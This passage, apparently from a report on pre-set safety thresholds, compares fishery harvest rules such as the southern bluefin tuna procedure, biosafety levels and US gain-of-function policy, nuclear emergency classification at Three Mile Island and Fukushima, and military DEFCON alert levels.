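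A cap on yearly changes can also delay a cut that the stock needs. The European Union's 2004 recovery plan for North Sea cod required the spawning stock to grow by 30 percent a year but also limited quota changes to 15 percent a year. Kvamsdal and colleagues found that when the two requirements conflicted, the limit on quota changes prevailed. Fishing mortality did not fall below the plan's ceiling of 0.65 until 2007. Norway and Russia's rule for Barents Sea cod handles this conflict better. It limits quota changes to 10 percent a year, but the limit lapses when the spawning stock is below its precautionary level or managers expect it to fall there.

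### Testing a rule by simulation

Floors, caps, ramps and assessment errors interact in ways that are hard to predict from the formula. Scientists therefore test candidate rules with *management strategy evaluation*, which simulates decades of fishing under each rule. The simulation uses an *operating model*, a simulated fish population whose true size is known. For each simulated year, the computer generates the catch and survey data that scientists would have collected, including errors. The rule sets a catch from those data alone. The computer then removes that catch and simulates how the remaining fish grow, breed and die.

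At the end of each run, the scientists check how much the boats caught, how sharply the quota changed and whether the stock fell below its limit. They repeat this for many possible versions of the stock, such as ones with fewer young fish or more unreported catch, because they do not know which is real. A good rule performs acceptably in all of them, even if another rule does better in the version that scientists consider most likely.

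Fischer and colleagues used this method to test a rule for stocks with too little data for a full assessment. About half of the 175 stocks on which ICES gave advice in 2020 were short of data. The rule multiplies the latest survey index, a relative measure of how many fish there are, by a target harvest rate, and reduces the catch further when the index falls below a trigger. Because they had no estimate of Blim, they set the trigger by default at 1.4 times the lowest index on record. They ran the rule on 29 simulated stocks with three fishing histories, typically for 50 years and with 500 random repetitions of each case. They then used a search algorithm to tune the rule's settings, penalising any version with more than a 5 percent risk of pushing a stock below its limit.

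The tuned rule gave higher long-term catches than rules that follow the trend in the index, while keeping the risk low. However, the range of harvest rates that worked well could be narrow, and a badly chosen rate could do serious damage. Managers of such stocks have little data for choosing the rate.

Simulations test a rule only under the conditions that modellers thought to include. In 2010, managers of Greenland halibut off Newfoundland and Labrador adopted a simulation-tested rule, along with a separate procedure for setting quotas when conditions fell outside the tested range. As of 2016, extreme results from two surveys had triggered that procedure every year since 2011.

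### Southern bluefin tuna

The fullest record of a tested rule in use comes from the fishery for southern bluefin tuna, a large fish prized for sashimi in Japan. Japan, Australia, Indonesia and other fishing nations manage it through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). Catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s. By 2011, scientists estimated that the spawning stock was between 3 and 7 percent of its original size.

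Work on a rule began in 2002, but its developers had to start again halfway through when they discovered that fleets had significantly under-reported their catches. In 2009 the members gave themselves an incentive to finish. According to CCSBT's *Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011), if no procedure was ready for 2012, the quota would fall to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes unless they decided otherwise. The quota at the time was 9,449 tonnes, so this would have been a cut of more than a third.

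The members adopted the Bali Procedure in October 2011. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) set the aim as a 70 percent chance of rebuilding the stock to 20 percent of its original size by 2035. The procedure used an aerial survey of young fish and the catch rates of longline boats, which fish with long lines of baited hooks. It set quotas for three years at a time, and any change from one quota to the next had to be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes.

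The procedure later lost one of its inputs when the aerial survey ended. In 2019 the Commission replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure, which has a higher target, a 50 percent chance of reaching 30 percent by 2035. The new procedure keeps the three-year quotas and the limits on change, and takes data from three sources.

- *Gene-tagging* estimates the number of two-year-old fish. Researchers take tissue from live fish, release them, and later look for the same DNA among fish that boats have caught. If they sampled 1,000 fish, later checked 10,000 and found 10 matches, they would estimate a population of about a million.
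- *Longline catch rates* show how many fish the Japanese fleet catches for a given amount of fishing.
- *Close-kin genetics* tracks the number of adults. Researchers compare DNA from adults and juveniles to find parents with their offspring, and juveniles that share one parent. The more adults there are, the rarer these pairs will be.

The three sources change the quota through the formula

new quota = old quota × (1 + c + k) × g.

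According to CCSBT's *Non-Technical Summary of the Cape Town Procedure*, c comes from catch rates, k from close-kin genetics and g from gene-tagging. The catch-rate term has no effect on the quota while the four-year average catch rate stays between two fixed bounds, and the gene-tagging term has a similar neutral range. These ranges keep small, possibly random movements in the data from changing the quota. The close-kin term is positive if the adult stock is growing faster than it needs to reach the target by 2035, and negative if more slowly.

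CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the quota calculation for 2027 to 2029. The gene-tagging estimate was about 1.83 million two-year-olds, inside the neutral range of 1 to 2.6 million, so g was 1. Catch rates averaged 1.99, well above the upper bound of about 1.42, so c was 0.361. The close-kin term k was 0.008. Together, these terms multiplied the old quota of 20,647 tonnes by 1.37, an increase of 7,633 tonnes. The cap limited the increase to 3,000 tonnes, making the new quota 23,647 tonnes a year.

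Nearly all of the proposed increase came from the catch rates, which scientists had doubts about. According to CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025), the Japanese fleet now fishes in fewer places and for less of the year, so statisticians must fill growing gaps in the data. In 2020 they traced one unusually high value to the way their models handled those gaps. Takahashi and Itoh's *A check of operating model predictions from the viewpoint of implementation* (2025) adds that a separate index of one-year-old fish had stayed low while the catch rates were high. If the catch rates are misleading, the cap has more than halved the resulting error.

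The cap would slow a necessary cut just as much. In 2011, 3,000 tonnes was almost a third of the quota, but it is only about 13 percent of the quota for 2027 to 2029, so the procedure alone could not reduce the catch by more than about 13 percent in the following three years. The long cycle adds to the delay, because the 2025 calculation sets quotas until the end of 2029 but used catch rates only up to 2024.

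The procedure's escape clause is supposed to deal with such cases. Every year scientists check whether the latest data fall within the range that covers 95 percent of their simulations. If a value falls outside it, they can declare *exceptional circumstances*, judge how serious the problem is and recommend a different quota. They can also do so when the monitoring changes. They declared exceptional circumstances in 2025 because budget cuts had altered the gene-tagging programme, and in 2026 because the latest catch rate was above the range. Both times they left their quota advice unchanged, reasoning in 2026 that the upward trend in catch rates meant that the risk to the stock was low. But a catch rate that high may also be a sign that the indicator has stopped tracking the stock, and the stock assessment cannot fully rule this out because it uses the same data.

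CCSBT reports that that assessment, in 2026, put the stock's reproductive output at 28 percent of its unfished level, with a range of 21 to 37 percent. This measure gives extra weight to older fish, which breed more successfully. It was 10 percent at its lowest point in 2009, 20 percent in the 2020 assessment and 23 percent in the 2023 assessment. Accounts of the recovery often give a lower starting figure of about 5 percent, which refers to the weight of fish aged ten or more. On that measure, the stock has reached 23 percent. CCSBT now expects to meet the 30 percent target by 2028, seven years early.

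The procedure does not account for all of this recovery, which began before its first quota took effect in 2012. Reported catches also fell short of the quota by 386 to 2,513 tonnes in every year from 2017 to 2024. Still, the quota more than doubled between 2011 and 2024 while the stock kept growing. Members have so far adopted the procedure's figures, according to a Pew officer quoted in Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025), although they have been free to weigh other data since 2021. Spencer Roberts, a marine ecology researcher at the University of Miami, told Mongabay that a predator at less than a quarter of its historic numbers is no success story. His objection is to the target, which the members had to choose because simulation could not determine it.

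The procedure also depends on members continuing to pay for the data. After scientists warned that the cuts to gene-tagging could mean the Commission was no longer following its own procedure, members restored full funding, but only for 2026. A review in 2027 will consider whether the Commission can manage with smaller or less frequent surveys.

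## Writing the safeguards in advance for dangerous pathogens

A laboratory that handles a dangerous virus needs sealed rooms, filtered air and trained staff, and it cannot produce them on the day the virus arrives, whereas a fishing fleet can comply with a lower quota by staying in port. Microbiologists therefore decide in advance which safeguards go with which degree of danger, and laboratories put them in place before the work starts. Their scheme of four *biosafety levels* was the model for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The scheme is harder to apply to altered organisms than to known ones, because nobody can be sure beforehand how dangerous an altered organism will be. The US government has changed its rules for the riskiest work on them several times since 2014.

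### Four groups and four levels

Organisms are ranked by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. According to the main US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, an organism's risk group reflects how readily it infects people or animals, how severe the disease is, how it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat it.

- Group 1 organisms, such as harmless laboratory strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, do not make healthy adults ill.
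- Group 2 organisms, such as *Salmonella*, cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat.
- Group 3 organisms, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, can cause serious or fatal disease, but treatment may be available.
- Group 4 organisms, such as Marburg virus, can cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat.

A biosafety level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. Each level keeps the safeguards of the one below it and adds more.

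| Level | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handwashing, no food or drink, care with needles | Coats, and gloves where needed | Ordinary laboratory with a sink |
| 2 | Training on the particular pathogens, restricted entry during work | Ventilated safety cabinet for steps that might splash or create airborne droplets | Self-closing doors, a means of sterilising waste |
| 3 | Tighter control of entry, medical monitoring of staff | Safety cabinet for all open work with infectious material, respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inward |
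| 4 | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, or air-fed full-body suits | Separate building or isolated zone with its own filtered air and treatment of liquid waste |

A university that wants to study tuberculosis can therefore learn what rooms it needs and what they will cost before it applies for a grant, while it can still choose a different project. Before a level 3 laboratory opens, its operators must also verify that features such as the inward airflow work. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, a guide for people who work in the college's laboratories, advises against working with group 4 pathogens.

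An organism's group number often matches the level at which a lab handles it, but it does not have to. In a draft of its manual, the World Health Organization called the assumption that they always match a "misconception", because the danger also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis are in group 3, but a technician who prepares a patient's sputum sample for a tuberculosis test may be able to work at level 2 if no step throws droplets into the air. A researcher who grows the same bacteria in quantity needs level 3.

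The risk group therefore sets a starting point, and a person then has to judge the particular experiment. The US manual calls for a risk assessment of each protocol because no single document could cover every combination of organism and procedure. At institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, a local biosafety committee reviews the researcher's assessment.

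### From Asilomar to a condition of funding

The scheme owes much to a debate about genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the research could resume. They recommended matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and advised against a few experiments altogether. NIH turned this approach into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits those guidelines with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research. The manual, which covers infectious organisms more generally, first appeared in 1984.

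The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes the manual with NIH, presents the sixth edition as advisory. But institutions that do research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow the NIH Guidelines as a condition of funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties. A partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins. Outside that program, federal rules generally do not cover privately funded research.

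The NIH Guidelines make it harder to weaken safeguards than to strengthen them. A local committee may raise a project's containment level itself, but it needs NIH's approval to lower it. This protects the committee from pressure by colleagues who find level 3 slow and expensive. In August 2026, NIH proposed relaxing the approval requirement. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft, local committees could lower containment for group 2 agents themselves. For groups 3 and 4, NIH would have to approve the first request for each agent, after which local committees could approve later ones.

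The current guidelines also set triggers for reporting accidents. An institution must tell NIH immediately about an overt exposure at level 2, and about even a potential exposure at levels 3 and 4. The draft would also require institutions to post all their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they would no longer have to send to NIH. At present, outsiders can obtain the reports through freedom of information requests.

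### When nobody knows the risk group

The safeguards can leave people unprotected if the assessment behind them is wrong. Suppose a laboratory heats a culture of tuberculosis bacteria to kill them and sends it to colleagues who work at level 2. If some of the bacteria survive without anyone noticing, the colleagues will not be adequately protected, even if they follow every level 2 rule.

A similar problem arises when researchers alter an organism. Scientists can place a natural pathogen in a risk group because doctors have seen what it does to patients. No one has yet been infected with a new hybrid, so the researcher and the committee must predict its behaviour from its parents and the intended change. In its request for comment, NIH asked whether risk groups remain a useful baseline when researchers are modifying the agent, or whether biosafety levels would work better.

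A dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, shows what can happen when people disagree about such a prediction. *Gain-of-function* research makes a pathogen better able to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts, often to learn how it might evolve. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function projects that officials could reasonably anticipate would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH was funding coronavirus research in Wuhan through EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit, and an NIH committee had to advise on which proposals the pause covered.

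The experiments went ahead. Some of the hybrid viruses later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice that carried human genes, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has criticized the research. Peter Daszak, who led EcoHealth Alliance, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, each told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition of the work covered by the pause. Critics called that testimony false.

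Part of the disagreement arises because the rule depended on what officials could anticipate before an experiment, whereas the critics point to what the experiment produced. The rule can therefore miss an experiment with a surprising result even if everyone applies it honestly. This disagreement is separate from the origin of Covid-19, which remains unproven.

### Three referrals in five years

In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the pause with a review. NIH and other funding agencies had to refer a proposal to their parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. GAO's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to be highly transmissible and virulent, and able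 to cause significant illness or death. "Enhanced" meant that researchers had made the pathogen more transmissible or virulent. A panel at HHS weighed the risks and benefits and gave the funding agency a non-binding recommendation.

By January 2023 the department had reviewed only three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Agencies may have been considering very little work of this kind, or their staff may have seldom recognised it. GAO could not rule out the second explanation. It concluded that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" and recommended a clear standard for "reasonably anticipated", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*.

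The public could not check the referrals either. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) recommended that HHS publish more about how it assesses risk, including the outcomes of its reviews and the total number of projects on higher-risk pathogens. GAO lists that recommendation as open. Without that total, outsiders cannot tell whether three referrals is a small share of the risky projects or nearly all of them. Bank supervision is easier to audit in this respect because every failed bank appears in the records, whether or not it triggered the rule.

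In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that combined the review of enhanced pathogens with the rules for *dual-use* research, whose results someone could turn into a weapon. More studies would need special review, though the policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

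The 2024 policy had an effective date of May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy within 120 days to replace the 2024 one.

### A pause without a way out

NIH had to apply the suspension before that policy existed. It defined the dangerous work as research on a disease-causing agent or toxin that enhances its pathogenicity or increases its transmissibility, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025). The executive order limited the term to research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that sought or achieved one of the outcomes on its list. In 2025 the suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis,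 according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article that the Chinese site Huxiu republished from 科技导报. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen. If they are right, many of the 40 suspensions were false alarms.

The White House issued the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

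1. making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a host population more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

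Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

A laboratory might expose tuberculosis bacteria to a new antibiotic to learn which mutations make them resistant. The work meets the first condition because its purpose is to produce resistance. Whether it meets the second depends on how far a resistant strain might spread after an escape and how much weight reviewers give the potential medical benefit, which they must also consider under the policy. Careful experts could disagree, and the answer determines whether the project is eligible for funding.

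The policy places a review between the ban and ordinary research. If experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" that a project will lead to one of the outcomes, it goes to a new independent body. The body checks that the project does not fall under the ban and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. A "substantial" risk leads to a ban, but the policy does not put a number on either term, whereas the rule for Grand Banks cod specifies a 10 percent chance.

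Under the biosafety levels, researchers may do more dangerous work if they accept more containment. Under the 2026 policy, more containment is not enough to allow a banned project. The mitigation plan has to change the experiment so that the banned outcome does not occur. This makes the ban a sharp cutoff, like the rule that closes a fishery, and it puts similar pressure on how projects are classified.

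The principal investigator, who leads the project, makes the first classification and attests to it in writing. The institution must then certify the application, and the funding agency looks for cases that both have missed. Investigators have an incentive to answer "no" because it avoids a risk-benefit analysis and a review that could take months. To counter this, the review body may audit up to 25 percent of "no" answers a year. If an answer is false, the researcher and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. An investigator who discovers that a project may have crossed into the banned category must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours.

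The same penalties apply to failing to recognise banned work that arises unexpectedly, which gives honest researchers a reason to avoid borderline subjects. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, said in the article Huxiu republished that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch thought that in practice it could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Officials reply that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

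Some risky work remains outside the policy. Institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to follow it, and the White House acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation. Researchers may also design dangerous agents on a computer, as long as no country or organisation on the government's list of concern takes part. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent.

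The 2025 suspension stays in force. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will end once agencies have published their guidance and the review body exists. The agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the body and until November 17 to issue the guidance. A November 17 newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the policy but mentions no agency guidance. By then, the scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025 had waited more than a year for a procedure they could apply through, whereas the biosafety levels list the safeguards researchers need before work begins.

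## Classifying a nuclear emergency under time pressure

A review of a risky pathogen experiment can take months, but when something goes wrong at a US nuclear power plant, the staff have 15 minutes to decide how serious it is. Their emergency plan sets out four classes of emergency, the conditions for each, and the actions that follow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, adopted this scheme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators took almost three hours to declare an emergency. Plants have since classified a few serious events quickly, but none has had to declare the highest class.

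Armed forces also write down in advance what they will do at each alert level, but a leader or commander decides whether to raise the level and has to consider that doing so might provoke an enemy.

### The four classes

The classes and their purposes come from the NRC's *Emergency Classification*.

| Class | Situation | Expected release of radiation | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|---|
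| Unusual Event | Safety may be declining, or there is a security threat | None that needs action outside the plant | Operations staff stand ready |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Far below the federal guides | Emergency staff stand ready and local authorities get regular information |
| Site Area Emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Below the guides beyond the site boundary | Emergency centres open, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff report to their posts |
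| General Emergency | Severe core damage has happened or is about to, or attackers control the plant | Above the guides outside the site | Planned measures to protect the public, with continuous dose monitoring |

The federal guides, issued by the Environmental Protection Agency, give the projected doses at which officials should consider protecting the public, such as 1 to 5 rem over four days for evacuation or sheltering indoors. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.

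The three lower classes mostly serve to get responders into position. In a Site Area Emergency, the people who would run an evacuation go to their posts, but residents can normally stay at home. A needless declaration at this stage wastes some staff time and causes some public worry, while a late one leaves less time for an evacuation if one is needed.

### From a reading to a class

The thresholds between the classes are *emergency action levels*, which the NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers". Plants can adapt them from a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In a draft of the latest edition, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, an Alert applies when a release would give someone outside the plant more than 10 millirem, about the dose from a chest X-ray.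 The usual levels for the two higher classes are 100 millirem and 1,000 millirem (1 rem).

Radiation outside the plant is a late sign, so other action levels cover earlier signs, such as a loss of electricity. Some of these levels refer to the three barriers that hold in the radioactive material: the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling system, and the containment building. The plant must declare an Alert if either of the first two is under threat, a Site Area Emergency if any two are under threat, and a General Emergency if two have failed and the third has failed or is under threat.

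The 15 minutes begin when the control room has information showing that conditions have passed an action level. Staff must check that it is valid, for example by comparing two instruments or sending someone to look, and still declare on time. If they need a laboratory result or a dose calculation, the 15 minutes begin when the result arrives, so a slow analysis can delay a declaration without breaking the limit. Once they declare, they have another 15 minutes to notify the state and county authorities and up to an hour to notify the NRC.

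Suppose a storm cuts every power line into a plant at 2:00 a.m. The reactor shuts down automatically, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, so the cooling pumps still need electricity. Two diesel generators start. The emergency classes below follow thresholds common at US plants.

| Time | Event | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2:06 | The grid operator says repairs will take hours | Unusual Event, for losing outside power for 15 minutes or more |
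| 3:30 | One generator breaks down and mechanics say it needs a new part | Alert, for having a single source of power left for 15 minutes or more |
| 4:10 | The other generator stops | Site Area Emergency by 4:25, if nobody has restored power |
| 6:40 | Coolant is falling and thermometers above the core show that cooling is failing | General Emergency |

At 2:06 the shift manager declares an emergency without waiting for the outage to reach 15 minutes, because it clearly will. At 4:10 nobody knows whether the generator will restart, so the manager can use the 15 minutes to find out. The 15 minutes allowed for a declaration run at the same time as the 15-minute outage condition, for a total of 15 minutes rather than 30. The state and counties should hear of the Site Area Emergency by 4:40. A plant would declare a General Emergency before the coolant level fell if its managers concluded that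 they could not restore power within a set time, often four hours.

When the plant declares a General Emergency at 6:40, it also recommends how to protect the public, commonly by evacuating everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. The governor or another official decides whether to order an evacuation, so the trigger is close to automatic inside the plant but only advisory outside it.

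If an operator instead restarts the second generator at 4:20, the plant avoids the Site Area Emergency. The same applies to other faults that an operator corrects before the manager finishes classifying them. This spares the public unnecessary measures, but it also means that a slow manager may avoid a declaration that a faster one would have made. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guide warns that the 15 minutes are not a "grace period" for fixing the problem. If staff later discover that they overlooked an emergency and it has already ended, they do not declare it, but they must report it to the NRC within an hour.

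The manager may also use judgement to declare an emergency that no action level covers, if it fits the definition of a class. The manager has much less freedom not to declare one. The guide exempts planned work and brief readings during a normal plant response, but any other valid reading above the action level requires a declaration. Biosafety committees similarly need approval to weaken a safeguard but not to strengthen one.

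### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, shut down just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. They declared a site emergency at about 6:56, after radiation alarms had sounded, and a general emergency at 7:24, by which time the core was severely damaged.

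According to the president's commission on the accident (1979), the plant's plan defined a site emergency as an event with the potential for an uncontrolled release of radioactivity to the immediate surroundings, and a general emergency as one with the potential for serious radiological consequences for the public. To apply these definitions, operators had to understand the accident well enough to predict its consequences. The NRC's 1980 rules instead required plants to link each emergency class to specific conditions. Operators who see coolant fall below an action level must now declare an emergency even if they cannot explain why it fell.

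People can misinterpret a measurement if they do not know where it was taken. On March 30, 1979, a helicopter recorded 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent at the Three Mile Island plant. NRC staff near Washington had just calculated that a release could produce the same dose rate at ground level outside the plant, and they took the reading as confirmation. Senior NRC officials recommended an evacuation. Radiation on the ground was far lower. Governor Richard Thornburgh did not order an evacuation, but he advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area.

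### Drills and real events

The NRC scores each plant on how often it makes classifications, notifications and recommendations to the public accurately and on time in drills, exercises and real emergencies. A plant that did so 190 times out of 200 would score 95 percent. Under the NRC's long-standing indicator, which covers two years, a score below 90 percent brings extra inspection, and one below 70 percent counts as a more serious problem. Almost all plants stay above 90 percent.

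This shows that trained staff can usually apply the table within 15 minutes when they are expecting an emergency. It is weaker evidence of how a night shift would handle a fault that no scenario has covered. In a real event, the NRC judges a declaration by what staff could have known at the time, even if the plant later withdraws it because of new information. Otherwise managers would have a reason to wait until they were certain.

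Real declarations are mostly minor. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, plants declared 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013, or about one declaration for every three reactors. None led to a serious accident, but that doesn't make them all false alarms, because the lower classes exist to prepare staff for events that usually end well.

Site Area Emergencies have been rare. In March 1990, a truck hit a support for a power line at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where a reactor was shut down for refuelling. One of the reactor's diesel generators was out for maintenance, and the other started but did not keep running. The plant declared a Site Area Emergency 20 minutes after losing power, and operators restored power at 36 minutes. The classification was quick, but the outage hampered the usual communication line to local authorities, which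 caused problems with the notifications.

No US plant has declared a General Emergency since Three Mile Island. The evidence therefore suggests that the scheme can produce prompt declarations in the lower classes, but it cannot show how well officials would handle the evacuation that follows a General Emergency.

### Two hours in Tokyo

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut nearly all power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japanese law tied a national nuclear emergency to listed events, including the loss of emergency core cooling. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could no longer confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors. It treated this lack of information as meeting the threshold and reported the emergency at 4:45 p.m. The law required the prime minister to declare a nuclear emergency immediately once the responsible minister had confirmed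 the event. Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared one at 7:03 p.m., two hours and 18 minutes after the report.

The government's investigation committee traced part of the delay to the prime minister's office. The industry minister, Banri Kaieda, asked Kan to approve the declaration shortly before 6 p.m. Kan asked questions about the law and the condition of the plant, then left for a meeting with other party leaders. TEPCO's later analysis suggested that water in one reactor fell below the top of the fuel at about that time. Fukushima prefecture ordered people within two kilometres to evacuate at 8:50 p.m., without waiting for the national government, which ordered a three-kilometre evacuation about half an hour later.

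Even with a written threshold and the word "immediately", the trigger was not automatic because one busy person still had to act. The delay probably did less harm than it could have because the large releases came later, but nobody in Tokyo could have relied on that.

Decision-makers also had no instrument readings of how much water remained in the plant's pools of used fuel. The NRC's chairman told Congress that one pool was dry, and the United States advised its citizens to stay 50 miles away from the plant. In fact, the pools held enough water to protect the fuel. In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to install reliable gauges, and the industry's guide now has three action levels that use them. An IAEA action plan after the accident also led to the agency's international guidance, *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024).

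### Whether 15 minutes is right

The deadline for notifying local authorities comes from a 1975 study of reactor accidents, which assumed that radioactive material could start to escape as little as 30 minutes after an accident began. Taking 15 minutes to classify the emergency and 15 to notify the authorities would use all of that time. Newer studies indicate that more than 30 minutes would be available, according to the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025).

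That document answers a petition by Thomas McKenna, who argued that evacuations under current guidance might kill more people than the radiation would. The evacuation of Fukushima gives his concern some weight. Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture, many among elderly people, to the hardships of evacuation and displacement. McKenna wanted the NRC to require that protective measures be likely to do more good than harm. The NRC agreed to consider the issue, including whether the timing of recommendations should reflect how fast an accident could develop at each type of reactor.

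The antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear was among the petition's opponents. One objection was that evacuation planning should expand, and another was that the newer studies made doubtful assumptions about equipment failures and resources. The NRC rejected both objections. Even if the studies are right, extra time would help only if people used it well. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the accident for almost three hours. The case for more time is strongest for the recommendation to the public, because officials have to weigh the danger of moving hospital patients. Classifying the event takes less thought if the action levels are clear.

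Other rule changes have already moved towards flexibility. In 2023 the NRC let developers of small and novel reactors choose a performance-based approach. They can use drills and other measures to show that they can carry out emergency functions, and they can size the planning zone to the reactor's possible releases, whereas large conventional reactors have zones about 10 miles in radius. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that small reactors respond more slowly to faults and would release less material, which weakens the reason for a deadline designed around large ones. In September 2025 the NRC (2025) issued a regulatory guide that covers the 2024 edition of the industry's action levels.

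In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed to make performance-based planning available for every type of reactor. Its proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, describes the changes as removing "prescriptive language of lesser safety significance". The public had until August 31 to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). As of early July, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on December 29, 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The McKenna petition is in a different docket, so a final rule might not settle the question of the 15 minutes.

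### Military alert levels

US forces have five levels of readiness, called DEFCON, from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent. Commands prepare lists of measures for each level, such as calling staff back from leave, loading weapons or moving aircraft to other airfields. As at a nuclear plant, each level has a planned response, but no published threshold determines the level, and the president, the defense secretary or a commander decides instead.

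On October 22, 1962, as President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, ordered DEFCON 3. Two days later the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2 and kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air. Leaving the decision to people allowed exceptions. General Lauris Norstad, who commanded NATO forces in Europe, was allowed to use his discretion and did not raise his forces to DEFCON 3 because he feared alarming allies and the Soviets. It also allowed surprises, as when General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, gave his orders over an uncoded radio channel that Soviet listeners could hear.

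In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops to the region alone. Senior US officials met late at night without President Richard Nixon, who was upstairs in the White House, and ordered DEFCON 3 as a signal to Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had not expected the public to learn of the alert so soon, but it was in the news by morning. Soviet leaders chose not to respond with an alert of their own, and the crisis eased.

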